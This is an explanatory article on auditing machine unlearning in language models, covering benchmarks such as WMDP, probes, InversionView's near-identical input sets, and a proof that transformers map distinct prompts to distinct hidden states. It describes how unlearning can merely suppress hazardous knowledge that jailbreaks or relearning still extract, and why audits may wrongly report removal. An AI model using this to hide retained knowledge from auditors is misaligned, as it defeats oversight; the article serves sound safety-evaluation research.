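# Using sets of inputs with identical representations to verify machine unlearning

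## Machine unlearning and the difference between removal and suppression

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose a chosen part of what it learned in training, without retraining it from scratch. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and most early work responded to data-protection law. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a person may ask a company to delete their data, and the company may already have trained a model on it. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, describe how researchers have since applied the term to copyrighted novels, artistic styles, planted backdoors and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

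Many machine unlearning methods now exist, but checking whether they worked is harder. A model that no longer gives the old answer may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have it but fail to express it, and the two cases can look the same from the model's outputs. One proposal for telling them apart is to examine the model's internals and find which inputs no longer produce different internal states. Judging this proposal requires a rough understanding of what those states are.

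### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on the subject, describes the path through a GPT-style model as follows. A table converts every token into a vector, that is, a list of d numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers of the same design, each of which makes two additions to every vector x:

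x ← x + attention(norm(x))

x ← x + feed_forward(norm(x))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers. The attention step mixes in information from earlier positions, using several attention heads in parallel, each with a different mixture. The feed-forward step is a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores determine the probabilities of the next token. The model then appends a token to the text and repeats the process.

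A hidden state is the vector that a model computes at a given layer and token position while processing an input. A prompt of twenty tokens in a model with 32 layers produces 640 hidden states, not counting intermediate products such as the output of one attention head. Any claim about a hidden state must therefore include the layer, position and component. Hidden states exist only while the model processes a particular prompt, unlike its weights, which are set by training and stay the same across prompts.

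Hidden states can carry facts that never appear in the output. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, and it answered Austin. They found a representation of Texas inside the model, although neither the question nor the answer mentions Texas. When they replaced it with the representation of California, the model answered Sacramento. Their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, but the swap is good evidence that the model used the fact that Dallas is in Texas.

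### Two goals under one name

An unlearning method starts with a trained model and a forget set, the data whose influence or content it should remove. The retain set is the data whose effects should stay. One could discard the model and train another on the retain set alone. Doing this for every request is too expensive for a large model, but the resulting model, called the retrained reference, is the standard for judging cheaper methods.

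Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the data), so the comparison is between distributions of models. Write A for a model retrained without the forget set and U for the unlearned model. A common definition, which borrows from the theory of differential privacy, requires that for every set R of possible weights

Pr[U ∈ R] ≤ e^κ · Pr[A ∈ R] + δ,

and that the same hold with U and A exchanged, for small tolerances κ and δ. With both at zero, nobody could tell even from the weights which of the two procedures had produced a given model.

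Private data fit this definition well. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a patient whose records were used to train a medical diagnosis model. The patient wants the model to be as it would have been without those records. Triantafillou and colleagues call this goal "untraining", and they stress that the untrained model may still diagnose the patient correctly, because the retrained reference will too if enough similar patients remain in the retain set. Untraining only has to remove the extra knowledge that came from training on this patient's records.

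An example's memorization score measures how much training on it raises the probability that a model gives its label. The score is that probability for a model trained on the full dataset, minus the same probability for a model trained on everything except that example. A picture of a cat labeled "chair" scores high, since only a model that trained on that picture would call it a chair. An ordinary picture of a cat scores close to zero, so perfect untraining on a forget set of such examples leaves the model as it is.

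A developer who wants a model to be useless for making a pathogen can collect some papers on the subject, but these are only samples of what the model should forget. Removing the effect of those papers would achieve nothing if the model kept everything it learned from a thousand similar ones. Triantafillou and colleagues reserve "unlearning" for removing the concept itself, so that the model matches one that never trained on any example of it. They concede that in practice nobody may be able to list all those examples. The forget set may not even be part of the original training data. The reference model is therefore defined in theory, but an auditor will rarely have one to compare against.

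Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, draw a similar distinction but apply the term to the opposite side. They argue that "machine unlearning" should mean only the deletion of a specified dataset, with the retrained reference as the test. They consider making a model incapable of something dangerous a question of policy, because somebody has to choose the boundary. Should a model that must not help with bombs lose only the step-by-step instructions, or a good deal of chemistry as well? If "Paris is the capital of France" has to go, must the model also lose "the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France"? These are fair questions, and they matter for any audit, because an auditor has to know exactly what should be missing. But developers still need to make models incapable of dangerous things, and most of the literature continues to use "unlearning" for both goals.

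### Removal and suppression

Whichever goal a developer has, the method can succeed in a deep or a shallow way. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the deep version a formal definition. Take a question that nobody could answer by guesswork, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has fully removed the information if and only if

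I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose the true year had been 1949 and all the training texts had reported it so. After full removal, the weights would not be predictably different.

Nobody can compute this quantity directly for a large model, so a practical criterion has to replace it. Removal means that no one can recover the knowledge from the model's hidden states or weights with less effort than it would take to teach the model that knowledge from scratch. Suppression means that the model no longer shows the knowledge in its output but still holds it internally. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) includes a separate level between the two for knowledge that a method has weakened inside the model but not eliminated.

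Suppression may be enough when a company keeps the weights private and is worried about ordinary customers stumbling on private details, as long as the model reliably withholds them. But in *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) recommend unlearning as a safety measure over refusal alone, because attackers can "jailbreak" a model with prompts that get around its training to refuse. They argue that an unlearned model would have no dangerous knowledge left to reveal. This argument holds only if the method removed the knowledge rather than suppressing it.

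### What the usual tests measure

Most evaluations are based on the model's outputs. The simplest method is to ask the model questions about the forget set and either count correct answers or measure how much its wording overlaps with the true answer (the ROUGE score). A low score counts as success, and for multiple-choice questions the target is chance accuracy.

Membership inference instead tests whether a given text was in the training data, usually from the model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts that text. An unusually low loss suggests that the model was trained on it. Lee and colleagues point out that an unlearning method can fail this test by leaving the loss too low or by raising it so high that the text stands out as one that somebody tried to erase. They therefore compare how well membership inference works on the unlearned model and on the retrained reference.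 This comparison is sensible for private records but not for hazardous knowledge, because a model could pass the test on every paper in the forget set and still have learned the same biology from other sources.

Three benchmarks recur throughout the literature.

The TOFU benchmark (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) consists of 200 fictitious authors with twenty question-and-answer pairs each. Researchers fine-tune a model (train it further on a small dataset) on all 200 and then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of them. Because the authors do not exist, the model can learn about them only from this fine-tuning, and a reference model fine-tuned on just the remaining authors takes little compute to train. The main score comes from a statistical test of whether the unlearned model and the reference model favour true answers over false ones to the same degree.

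MUSE uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It scores six properties: verbatim recall, knowledge of the content, leakage to membership inference, performance on the retain set, and how well the method works for large requests and for successive ones. Lee and colleagues tried eight methods, and only one avoided severe privacy leakage.

WMDP covers hazardous knowledge. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, so chance accuracy is 25 per cent. The questions test knowledge that leads up to or is closely related to the truly dangerous material, which the makers did not want to publish. There is no retrained model to compare against. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this set-up, with WMDP's collection of technical papers and documents as its forget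 set and Wikipedia text as its retain set, and it judges forgetting by accuracy on the questions.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that question accuracy, the score they use, "fails to assess whether knowledge has been fully removed", because a model may retain knowledge that its answers don't reveal.

### Why a wrong answer settles nothing

*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, who was born in Rantzau. A model trained by an unlearning method on false statements about Wattenbach might answer "Berlin" when asked where he was born, but it may well choose Rantzau when given Vienna, Rantzau and Berlin as options. In that case, the false statements have added a competing association without removing the true one. A model that had never learned the fact would spread its probability about evenly over the options,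 or decline to answer.

This suggests that a better output test would measure uncertainty as well as error. Sun and colleagues propose such a test, along with an unlearning method that trains the model to spread probability evenly across multiple-choice options. Their model refused to answer more than 90 per cent of open questions about the people it was meant to forget. But refusals and even spreads are also outputs, and a model can be trained to produce them just as it can be trained to say "Berlin".

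A model can keep information in its hidden states that doesn't affect its answers. The last step of the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix to get the scores, and only the differences between scores affect the output. If some direction in the hidden state raises every score by the same amount, information stored along it doesn't change the output. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and reports examples from real models. One MUSE question is about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning by a common method, the model answered 2004, but a decoder trained on its hidden states a few layers before the end produced the correct year, 2005. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes another way knowledge can survive unlearning, in which existing methods create neurons that counteract the target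 knowledge but leave it otherwise intact.

A correct answer also does not prove that knowledge was suppressed rather than removed. A random guess on WMDP is right one time in four, and a reference model retrained without the private data may still answer some questions about it correctly. Yoon and colleagues note that a model that refuses every question can have a lower ROUGE score than the reference. That score would count as the "best", even though it is further from the reference than the score of a model that sometimes answers correctly.

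### Inputs that a model fails to tell apart

Auditors have two established tools for detecting knowledge that a model's outputs don't reveal. A relearning attack trains the model a little further to see whether the knowledge comes back faster than a model could learn it from scratch. A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen piece of information from the audited model's hidden states. If either method finds nothing, it may just have been too weak to detect knowledge that remains.

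Inputs that a model fails to tell apart could show whether unlearning removed information or only suppressed it. If two prompts produce exactly the same vector at some site, no later computation that uses only that vector can treat them differently, and no probe at that site can separate them, however powerful it is. All the inputs that share a hidden state form an identical set. Including inputs whose hidden states lie within a small distance ε gives a near-identical set, also called an ε-preimage in the literature.

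The proposed audit, the input-set test, starts with a target attribute, a fact about an input that a model can supply only if it holds the knowledge in question, such as Wattenbach's birthplace. The auditor gives the model prompts that name many different people and groups into sets the prompts whose representations are close together at a site. If people from the same town cluster there, and nothing else about the prompts explains it, the model still holds their birthplaces. If prompts that differ only in this attribute fall into the same sets, the site no longer carries it.

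Auditors want to draw the second inference, but it is the more fragile of the two. It covers only the sites and prompts they examined, and the weights can hold knowledge that doesn't show up in those hidden states. Deeb and Roger make this criticism of probes. On models treated with RMU, the unlearning method introduced with WMDP, probes recover little of the knowledge but jailbreaks still extract it, so an audit that reported removal would be wrong. It is not known whether the input-set test would do better, because no one appears to have published a full trial of it on an unlearned language model.

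## InversionView: reading a hidden state from the inputs that produce it

Studying a neural network through the inputs it fails to distinguish is an idea that comes from research on vision and hearing. Two coloured lights are "metamers" if they look the same to people but consist of different wavelengths. *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019) applied the term to artificial networks. A model metamer is an image or sound that produces almost the same response at some layer of a network as a natural one does, even if the two look or sound different. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) later applied a similar idea to language models, and its method is the closest to the input-set test.

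### Images that a network merges

To make a metamer of a photograph, a researcher runs the photograph through the network and records the response A at a chosen layer. The researcher then takes an image of random noise and adjusts its pixels step by step, leaving the network's weights alone, so as to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where A′ is the response to the adjusted image. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, took 24,000 such steps per image. They kept the result only if it matched the photograph better than chance, judged against a million random pairs of images, and if the network gave both the same label. They matched the whole layer, and the later layers had nothing else to work from, so those matched as well.

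They then showed people each metamer for 300 milliseconds and asked which of 16 categories the object belonged to. Metamers from early layers still looked much like the photographs. In all ten standard vision networks, recognition fell with depth, to near chance at the last layers. Many of these images resembled noise. One, shown in MIT News' *Study* (2023), was generated from a photograph of a bear and looks like coloured static, although the network still labels it a bear.

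Other networks mostly failed to recognise the late-layer images too, and they largely had trouble with the same metamers as people did. A good part of what a network merges is therefore specific to that network and has little to do with the task. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this explanation by matching several networks at once, which should cancel the peculiarities of each. They got recognisable images even from late layers with convolutional networks, but not with standard vision transformers.

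Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, put a number on such differences. For a network m₁ and an input x, they define the "identically represented inputs" as every x′ with m₁(x′) = m₁(x). In practice they accept any x′ for which

‖m₁(x′) − m₁(x)‖ / ‖m₁(x)‖ ≤ δ

for some small δ. They take a batch of ordinary images, find a partner for each one that m₁ represents almost identically, and run both batches through a second network, m₂. If m₂ also gives the partners similar representations, it shares the invariances of m₁. Their score, STIR, measures this with a standard similarity index on which 1 is a perfect match.

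In one experiment, two copies of a small image classifier differed only in their random starting weights. The index was 0.967 when used in the usual way, to compare how the two networks represent ordinary images, but STIR was only 0.605 in one direction and 0.562 in the other. The direction matters because a network that represented every image identically would share all the invariances of any other network, but not the other way round. Two networks can therefore represent natural inputs very similarly and still differ considerably in which inputs they treat as identical. If language models behave the same way, an unlearned model and a retrained reference will have somewhat different sets of inputs with identical representations, even when the unlearning was perfect.

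The result also depends on which members of the set are examined, since the set may be infinitely large. STIR starts from random noise and uses whatever inputs the search finds. When Nanda and colleagues instead searched for inputs that m₁ maps to the same representation and m₂ maps as far apart as possible, the scores for the same two networks dropped to 0.085 and 0.064. For a pair of networks trained to resist adversarial images (images altered to cause mistakes), the scores fell from about 0.93 to below 0.1.

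Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, found the same sensitivity when people judged the images. Starting from noise, they searched for images that a network represents like a given photograph, then asked people whether each result looked more like the photograph or the starting noise. People chose the photograph about 5 per cent of the time for a standard ResNet50, a common image classifier, and 99.5 per cent of the time for a version trained on adversarial images. But these figures come from a search with no further constraints, and sampling different images from the same networks' sets changed the results. When the search also favoured natural-looking images, even the standard network's results picked up some of the photograph's colours and patterns. When it favoured images unlike the photograph, every network appeared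 to share almost nothing with human vision.

### From a hidden state back to text

Unlike pixels, tokens can't change by tiny amounts, so it is hard to adjust a text gradually until its hidden state matches another. Listing all possible texts is also infeasible, because their number grows exponentially with length. Huang and colleagues therefore train a second language model, the decoder, to generate texts that might produce a given hidden state.

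Their starting point is a simple account of what it means for a hidden state to carry information. Suppose a hidden state encodes that the subject of a sentence is John, and nothing else. It will then be the same for "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog", and different for a sentence about Mary. Given only the hidden state, one can find out what it encodes by collecting the sentences that produce it and looking for what they have in common. Formally, the near-identical set of a hidden state z is

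B = {x ∈ X : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε},

where X is the collection of valid inputs, f(x) is the hidden state that the model computes for x at the chosen site, D is a measure of distance and ε is the tolerance. Setting ε to zero would give the identical set, but different inputs rarely produce exactly the same hidden state in a realistic network. Huang and colleagues also have a reason of principle for the tolerance. Later parts of the model can pick up a large difference more easily than a tiny one, so they count information as present only if changing it moves the hidden state appreciably.

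InversionView measures distance by ‖f(x) − z‖ / ‖z‖ for its two smallest models. For the GPT-2 models it uses cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and ignores their lengths. It sets ε to 0.1 in three of its four cases and to 0.25 in the last. These values mean little without the distance measure they were used with. In GPT-2 small, the first measure led to the same readings as cosine distance, but only with ε at about 0.4.

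There is also no formula for choosing ε. The researchers look at how the inputs spread out around z and pick a value at which the set has a clear common feature. In one example, the hidden state comes from a model that adds three-digit numbers, given the sum 550 + 737. With ε below 0.009, every input in the set has 5 as the hundreds digit of the first number and 7 as the hundreds digit of the second. A slightly larger ε also admits sums with those two digits swapped, and an even larger one admits sums that share only the 5, in either hundreds place. Huang and colleagues argue that the threshold changes how specific the interpretation is but not its direction.

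That is fair for their purpose, but the choice matters more at one site in the same model. At the plus sign of 982 + 347, no two inputs in the task are more than 0.0184 apart, and replacing the hidden state with its average leaves the model's output practically unchanged. Huang and colleagues conclude that the site contains no usable information. With ε at 0.1, the near-identical set is the whole input space. But small differences remain. The inputs with the closest hidden states all begin with 98, and a sufficiently sensitive probe might detect such differences. An auditor checking whether information is gone, rather than whether the model uses it, would need a much smaller ε.

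The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the original model on many inputs and store each hidden state with its site and the input that produced it.
2. Train the decoder to reproduce the input from the hidden state and the site.
3. Give the decoder the hidden state z and sample many texts from it. Adding noise to z and raising the randomness of the sampling makes the texts more varied.
4. Run every text through the original model and measure how far its hidden state is from z, using the token position where the distance is smallest.
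5. Compare the texts inside the near-identical set with those outside it.

The fourth step keeps out any text that does not belong in the set, even if the decoder is bad. Huang and colleagues call this property correctness. Completeness, meaning that the samples represent the whole set, is harder to ensure. An incomplete sample makes a hidden state look more informative than it is. For example, if the decoder never produced sentences about John's dog, a reader might conclude that the hidden state encodes John being on leave.

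InversionView could check completeness directly in the addition task because there are only 810,000 possible sums. For eight hidden states, it computed the probability that the decoder assigns to every sum and found no sum inside the set with a disproportionately low probability. In the other tasks, it relied on counterexamples, which are inputs that would belong to the set if the paper's interpretation of the set were wrong. These all lay outside the set.

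### Counting, names and sums

Huang and colleagues first tested InversionView on a two-layer transformer that counts letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, the number of times v occurs before the bar, and it was right on 99.53 per cent of the test inputs. At the letter after the bar, before the first feed-forward step, the texts with nearly identical representations all had the same letter to be counted as the original, but they included both texts with three occurrences and texts with four. After that step, only texts with the correct count remained. At the colon, in the next layer, the count was still the same across texts but the letter could differ, so the set for a text about g could include texts about c or m.

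Here the sets show a small example of forgetting inside a model. The letter's identity is "largely (though not completely) removed", and with a narrow enough ε one can still find sets restricted to two letters. To confirm the route, the researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on an input that differed by one letter. Replacing the output of either of the two heads on the supposed route was enough to produce the whole change in the answer. Using inputs that differed in more than one letter, they found that the model also uses the length of the text as a rough guide to the count.

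GPT-2 small was a harder test because it was trained on ordinary text. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier identified 26 attention heads involved in this behaviour and worked out their roles through specially designed experiments. InversionView led to the same interpretation for 23 of them. For one head's output, for example, every text in the set had Justin receiving something, whatever the other details. For another's, the names varied but their order stayed the same.

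For two of the three exceptions, Wang and colleagues had supposed that the heads pass on the position of the repeated name, but the sets showed the name itself. The sets for the third head showed almost nothing. Huang and colleagues suggest that this head may signal that the text has the two-names pattern. They could not have seen such a signal, because their decoder produced almost only texts with that pattern. A feature shared by all the inputs in X cannot show up as a difference between them, so an auditor who tests only prompts about one subject will learn nothing about whether a site distinguishes that subject from others.

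For the third case, Huang and colleagues trained a two-layer model on three-digit addition, and it got 98.01 per cent of the test sums right. The sets showed how it arrives at the first digit of the answer. Three heads in the first layer collect the hundreds digits, and the fourth collects the tens digits, which determine whether to carry one into the hundreds. No head consistently supplies the carry from the ones. This rarely matters, because that carry can change the first digit only when the tens digits add up to 9. In 352 + 249, for example, the carry from 2 + 9 brings the tens to 10 and changes the first digit of the answer from 5 to 6. All of the model's mistakes were on sums whose tens digits add up to 9. It still got about 80 per cent of those sums right, where guessing would give 50, and the sets occasionally showed faint traces of the ones digits.

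On one input to this model, the head that collects tens digits attended almost entirely to a single digit, an 8. Yet every text in the input's near-identical set had another tens digit of at least 4, which is enough to produce a carry. The head had information about this second digit despite barely attending to it, because a smaller digit there would have changed the attention pattern. An auditor who looked only at attention weights would have missed this information.

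### Facts about the world in GPT-2 XL

In these three tasks, the answer follows from the prompt. Huang and colleagues also use GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to study questions that require facts the prompt does not contain, such as who created the LGA 775, a processor socket. They describe each fact as a subject (LGA 775), a relation (created by) and an attribute (Intel), and examine the output of attention heads at the last token of the prompt, where the model must produce the attribute.

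InversionView examined 25 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads. Earlier research had located the retrieval of attributes in the upper half of the network, so the researchers chose the heads there that most often made a sizeable contribution on about 1,000 facts the model can recall. Heads in the upper layers often do nothing on a given text, and then they attend almost entirely to the first token. Training on these idle outputs would have led the decoder to ignore the hidden state, so the researchers adapted the method to leave them out.

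InversionView also needed a larger decoder, GPT-2 Medium, trained on 32 million examples drawn from factual statements and general text. If a hidden state encodes only that the subject is Czech, a good decoder should suggest many different Czech subjects, so it must have learned some. Only 36 per cent of its samples fell within the set in the routine check during training, against 88.6 per cent for the addition model. With the distance threshold ε at 0.1, the decoder often produced too few varied texts to support a conclusion, so InversionView raised ε to 0.25. The paper could not determine whether the decoder was failing to find neighbours or there were none to find. For instance, a hidden state that encodes "related to Amazon and to audio" might have only Audible.com and Amazon Music as matching subjects in the data.

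Using 200 facts as prompts, InversionView finds that the 25 heads fall roughly into three groups. Six almost always carry the relation, if they carry anything. The set for one of these consists of texts about all sorts of products, each followed by "developed by". Five others almost always carry something about the subject. For one of these, one prompt produced a set of texts that mention Prague, Bohemia and other Czech matters, and another produced a set whose only common element was the word "Nokia". The remaining heads carry the subject on some prompts, the relation on others, and sometimes both.

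The sets about subjects are the ones that matter for unlearning. One of them contains Cebu, a city in the Philippines; Enrile, a Philippine municipality and surname; GMA, a television network; and the news programme *TV Patrol Southern Tagalog*. These names look nothing like one another, but they are all connected to the Philippines, and a model could hardly give them similar hidden states for that reason unless it had learned the connection. In the terms of the input-set test, this connection is a target attribute, and the set is evidence that the model still holds it.

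The decoder's knowledge cannot explain why GPT-2 XL represents Cebu and GMA similarly, because GPT-2 XL itself computes the hidden states that determine which of the decoder's suggestions belong to the set. The decoder does draw on its own knowledge when it suggests Philippine subjects, and many of the sentences it writes about them are false. That knowledge affects which members of the set are found, so a subject absent from the decoder's training data is unlikely to appear.

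A more serious worry is that texts may share a hidden state because they share words. On a single prompt, Huang and colleagues found one head that grouped texts by shared words and another that grouped them by a shared connection to Canada. The first head's set contained texts with the words "York" or "University", including the University of York, which is in England. The second head's set included York University, which is in Toronto, but not the University of York, although the two names are made of almost the same words. This is strong evidence that the second head's output depends on knowledge rather than spelling.

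The Canadian set also contained "U of York". This looked like an error, but when the researchers gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "U of York is located in", its most likely continuations included Toronto, Canada and Scarborough. With the full name, they included Yorkshire and England. The model places the university in different countries depending on how its name is written, and the set had revealed this mistake before the researchers prompted the model. Anyone checking whether a model has forgotten something would have to try several names for it, since the model may associate the knowledge with only some of them.

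The heads mostly did not look up the attribute that the prompt asked for. For a prompt that asked who owned something, the common feature of the set was "related to audio". In another case the set was about soccer, which was the requested attribute, but the closest text in it was about what language somebody speaks. For the economist Joseph Schumpeter, one head carried the profession and another carried the language or nationality of the region around Austria. The heads that carry subject information tend to carry the most prominent attribute, whatever the question.

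Huang and colleagues take this as support for an additive account of factual recall. For the LGA 775, some heads favour words related to the subject, such as "chip", "hardware" and "Intel". Other heads favour possible creators, such as "Apple", "Nintendo" and "Intel". When the model adds the heads' outputs, "Intel" scores highest. Huang and colleagues warn against strong conclusions because they examined only 25 heads and other models may work differently.

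This behaviour can help an auditor by revealing an attribute without the right question, but it can also mislead. If the heads under study carry only a person's profession, people from the same town will not cluster there, even if the model has stored where they were born. The results also come from reading samples by eye, and the researchers did not aim for a full account of the computation, though they had for counting and addition. The results are convincing evidence that such sets can exist in a language model, but they give little idea of how reliably an auditor would find them for a chosen fact.

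### Scaling the method up

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder needs training on relevant inputs, that someone has to test its completeness with counterexamples, and that reading the samples becomes laborious when there are many sites. They tried using Claude 3 to read the samples in the addition task. It identified the main information at almost every site, but it sometimes wrote that a pattern "always" held when the samples included an exception. They also note that their distance measures treat every dimension of a hidden state equally, which may not match how the model uses them.

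Two of the researchers later worked on a related difficulty in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025). A hidden state that combines the outputs of many heads encodes many things at once, so texts that agree on one attribute but differ on everything else may have hidden states that are far apart. Their method splits the space of hidden states into smaller subspaces, each of which should hold one kind of information. It rotates the space and divides its coordinates into groups, choosing the rotation that brings each hidden state as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within every group. The reasoning is that a subspace for a single variable, such as the previous token, contains only a limited number of distinct values, so close neighbours are easy to find, while mixing two variables in one subspace spreads the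 combinations out.

They then used InversionView to read the subspaces and found many of them interpretable. In GPT-2 small, where earlier work had established what certain sites contain, they tested how far the effect of changing one piece of information is concentrated in a single subspace. Their method averaged 0.71 and the best alternative 0.56, where a higher score means more concentrated. In models with two billion parameters, they found separate subspaces for knowledge taken from the prompt and knowledge stored in the weights. An unlearning audit examines stored knowledge, so a subspace for that knowledge would be a natural place to compare inputs.

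Other groups have trained much larger decoders. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) trained language models with eight billion parameters to reconstruct a prompt from its hidden states at a middle layer. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) includes a similar training stage, with an adapter that converts one model's hidden states into input for another. This would let an auditor use a decoder built on a different model from the one being audited.

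The most recent attempt, *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), comes closest to the search that InversionView requires. Its trained generators write texts to match a given hidden state, and they find closer matches than a search through a corpus of ten million tokens. On 400 hidden states from passages outside the training data, the average similarity was 0.80 for a single text and 0.87 for the best of 64. Similarity here is the cosine after subtracting the average hidden state, so 0.87 corresponds to a distance of 0.13. That would fall within the tolerance of 0.25 used for GPT-2 XL, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because of the subtraction.

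These decoders learn to recover the original text or something very near it in the model's representation. For the input-set test, an auditor also needs the dissimilar texts that share the hidden state, because they show what the model has stopped distinguishing. Huang and colleagues could check every candidate only for the addition model, which has 810,000 possible inputs.

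## The proof that language models almost never give two prompts the same state

InversionView accepts every text whose hidden state lies within a tolerance, partly because different inputs rarely produce exactly the same state. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason for this. It proves that a standard language model, taken as a function from prompts to hidden states, is almost certainly injective, meaning that no two different prompts produce the same hidden state. Every set of prompts with identical hidden states then contains only one prompt, so an auditor who looks for different prompts that an unlearned model represents identically will find none, however much the model has forgotten.

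### What the theorem covers

The theorem is about decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT and Llama, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Write r(s; θ) for the last layer's hidden state at the last token of prompt s, in a model with weights θ. The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length must be finite. The starting weights must come from a random distribution with a density, such as a bell curve, and training must consist of some finite number T of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one,

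s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T)

for all pairs of prompts at once.

The choice of the last token matters because the hidden state at each token depends only on the tokens up to that point. Two prompts that first differ at the sixth token, for example, have exactly the same hidden state at the fifth. An auditor who compares prompts about different people must therefore read the hidden state at or after the name.

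*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) shows that depth matters less. At any given layer, either some pair of prompts gets the same state whatever the weights are, or almost no choice of weights gives any two prompts the same state. The vector that enters the first layer depends only on the last token and its position, so prompts of the same length that end in the same token always share it.

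### How the proof works

A function is real-analytic if, near every point, it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so is any function built from them by adding, multiplying, composing, or dividing by something that is never zero. A transformer is built from such functions. Its matrix products are polynomials, its attention weights come from exponentials and a division, and its normalisation step includes a small constant that keeps the denominator above zero. The hidden state r(s; θ) is therefore a real-analytic function of the weights.

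Now fix two different prompts and define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

This function is zero exactly for the weights that give the two prompts the same state. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Other smooth functions can be zero throughout one region and positive elsewhere.

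One choice of weights that separates the prompts is enough to rule out "zero everywhere", and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, they switch off everything except the embeddings (the vectors for tokens and positions) and make those different. If the prompts differ only earlier, they set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first token that differs and copies it.

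Random starting weights have probability zero of falling in a set of measure zero. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and the union of finitely many sets of measure zero also has measure zero, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

Training is not a random draw, however, and it might steer the weights into a collision. One step of gradient descent on a loss L is the map

φ(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ),

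where η is the step size. The determinant of its matrix of derivatives measures how far the step stretches or shrinks volume near θ. This determinant is real-analytic too, and it is not zero everywhere, so it vanishes only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else, the step can bend and stretch the space of weights but can't flatten a region with volume into a thin surface. The weights still have a density after the step, and the same reasoning applies to the next one. The result holds even if an adversary picks the training examples.

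Von Strauss extends this part of the proof to Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent, and to any other smooth update that doesn't collapse volume to zero. An unlearning method that takes further gradient steps on a smooth objective meets the same conditions, so in theory the unlearned model keeps all prompts distinct, as the original did.

### Exceptions and the limits of real computers

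Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 models or model families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that all of them use real-analytic activation functions (the non-linear step inside each feed-forward network). The theorem does not cover networks that use the older ReLU function, which turns every negative number into zero and is not real-analytic. It also does not cover Boolean networks, which compute with zeros and ones and can give different inputs exactly the same state.

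Anyone can also create a collision deliberately by giving two tokens the same embedding. Prompts that differ only in which of the two tokens they use then produce identical hidden states. An unlearning method that overwrote one token's embedding with another's would create exact collisions, although methods based on gradient steps would not.

The proof treats weights and hidden states as real numbers with unlimited digits, but computers store them with limited precision. Von Strauss points out that the guarantee does not cover low-precision training or clipping (capping the size of weights or gradients).

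Counting shows that exact collisions must exist on a real computer. A hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, which take up 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Specifying a token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits. There are therefore more prompts of 3,900 tokens than there are possible hidden states, so some of these prompts must share a state. Almost all of them are meaningless strings, and counting does not identify a colliding pair. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary prompts collide.

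### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a large mixed text collection called The Pile, and Python code. They compared the last-token hidden states of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collision at any layer of any model they tested. They counted two states as colliding if the distance between them was below 10⁻⁶. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.620 at the last.

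A random sample could miss the prompts most likely to collide, so they also took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. That number fits Gemma 3 1B, whose vocabulary gives about 34 billion pairs per prompt, but GPT-2 Small, the other model in this test, has a much smaller vocabulary and so must have had fewer pairs.

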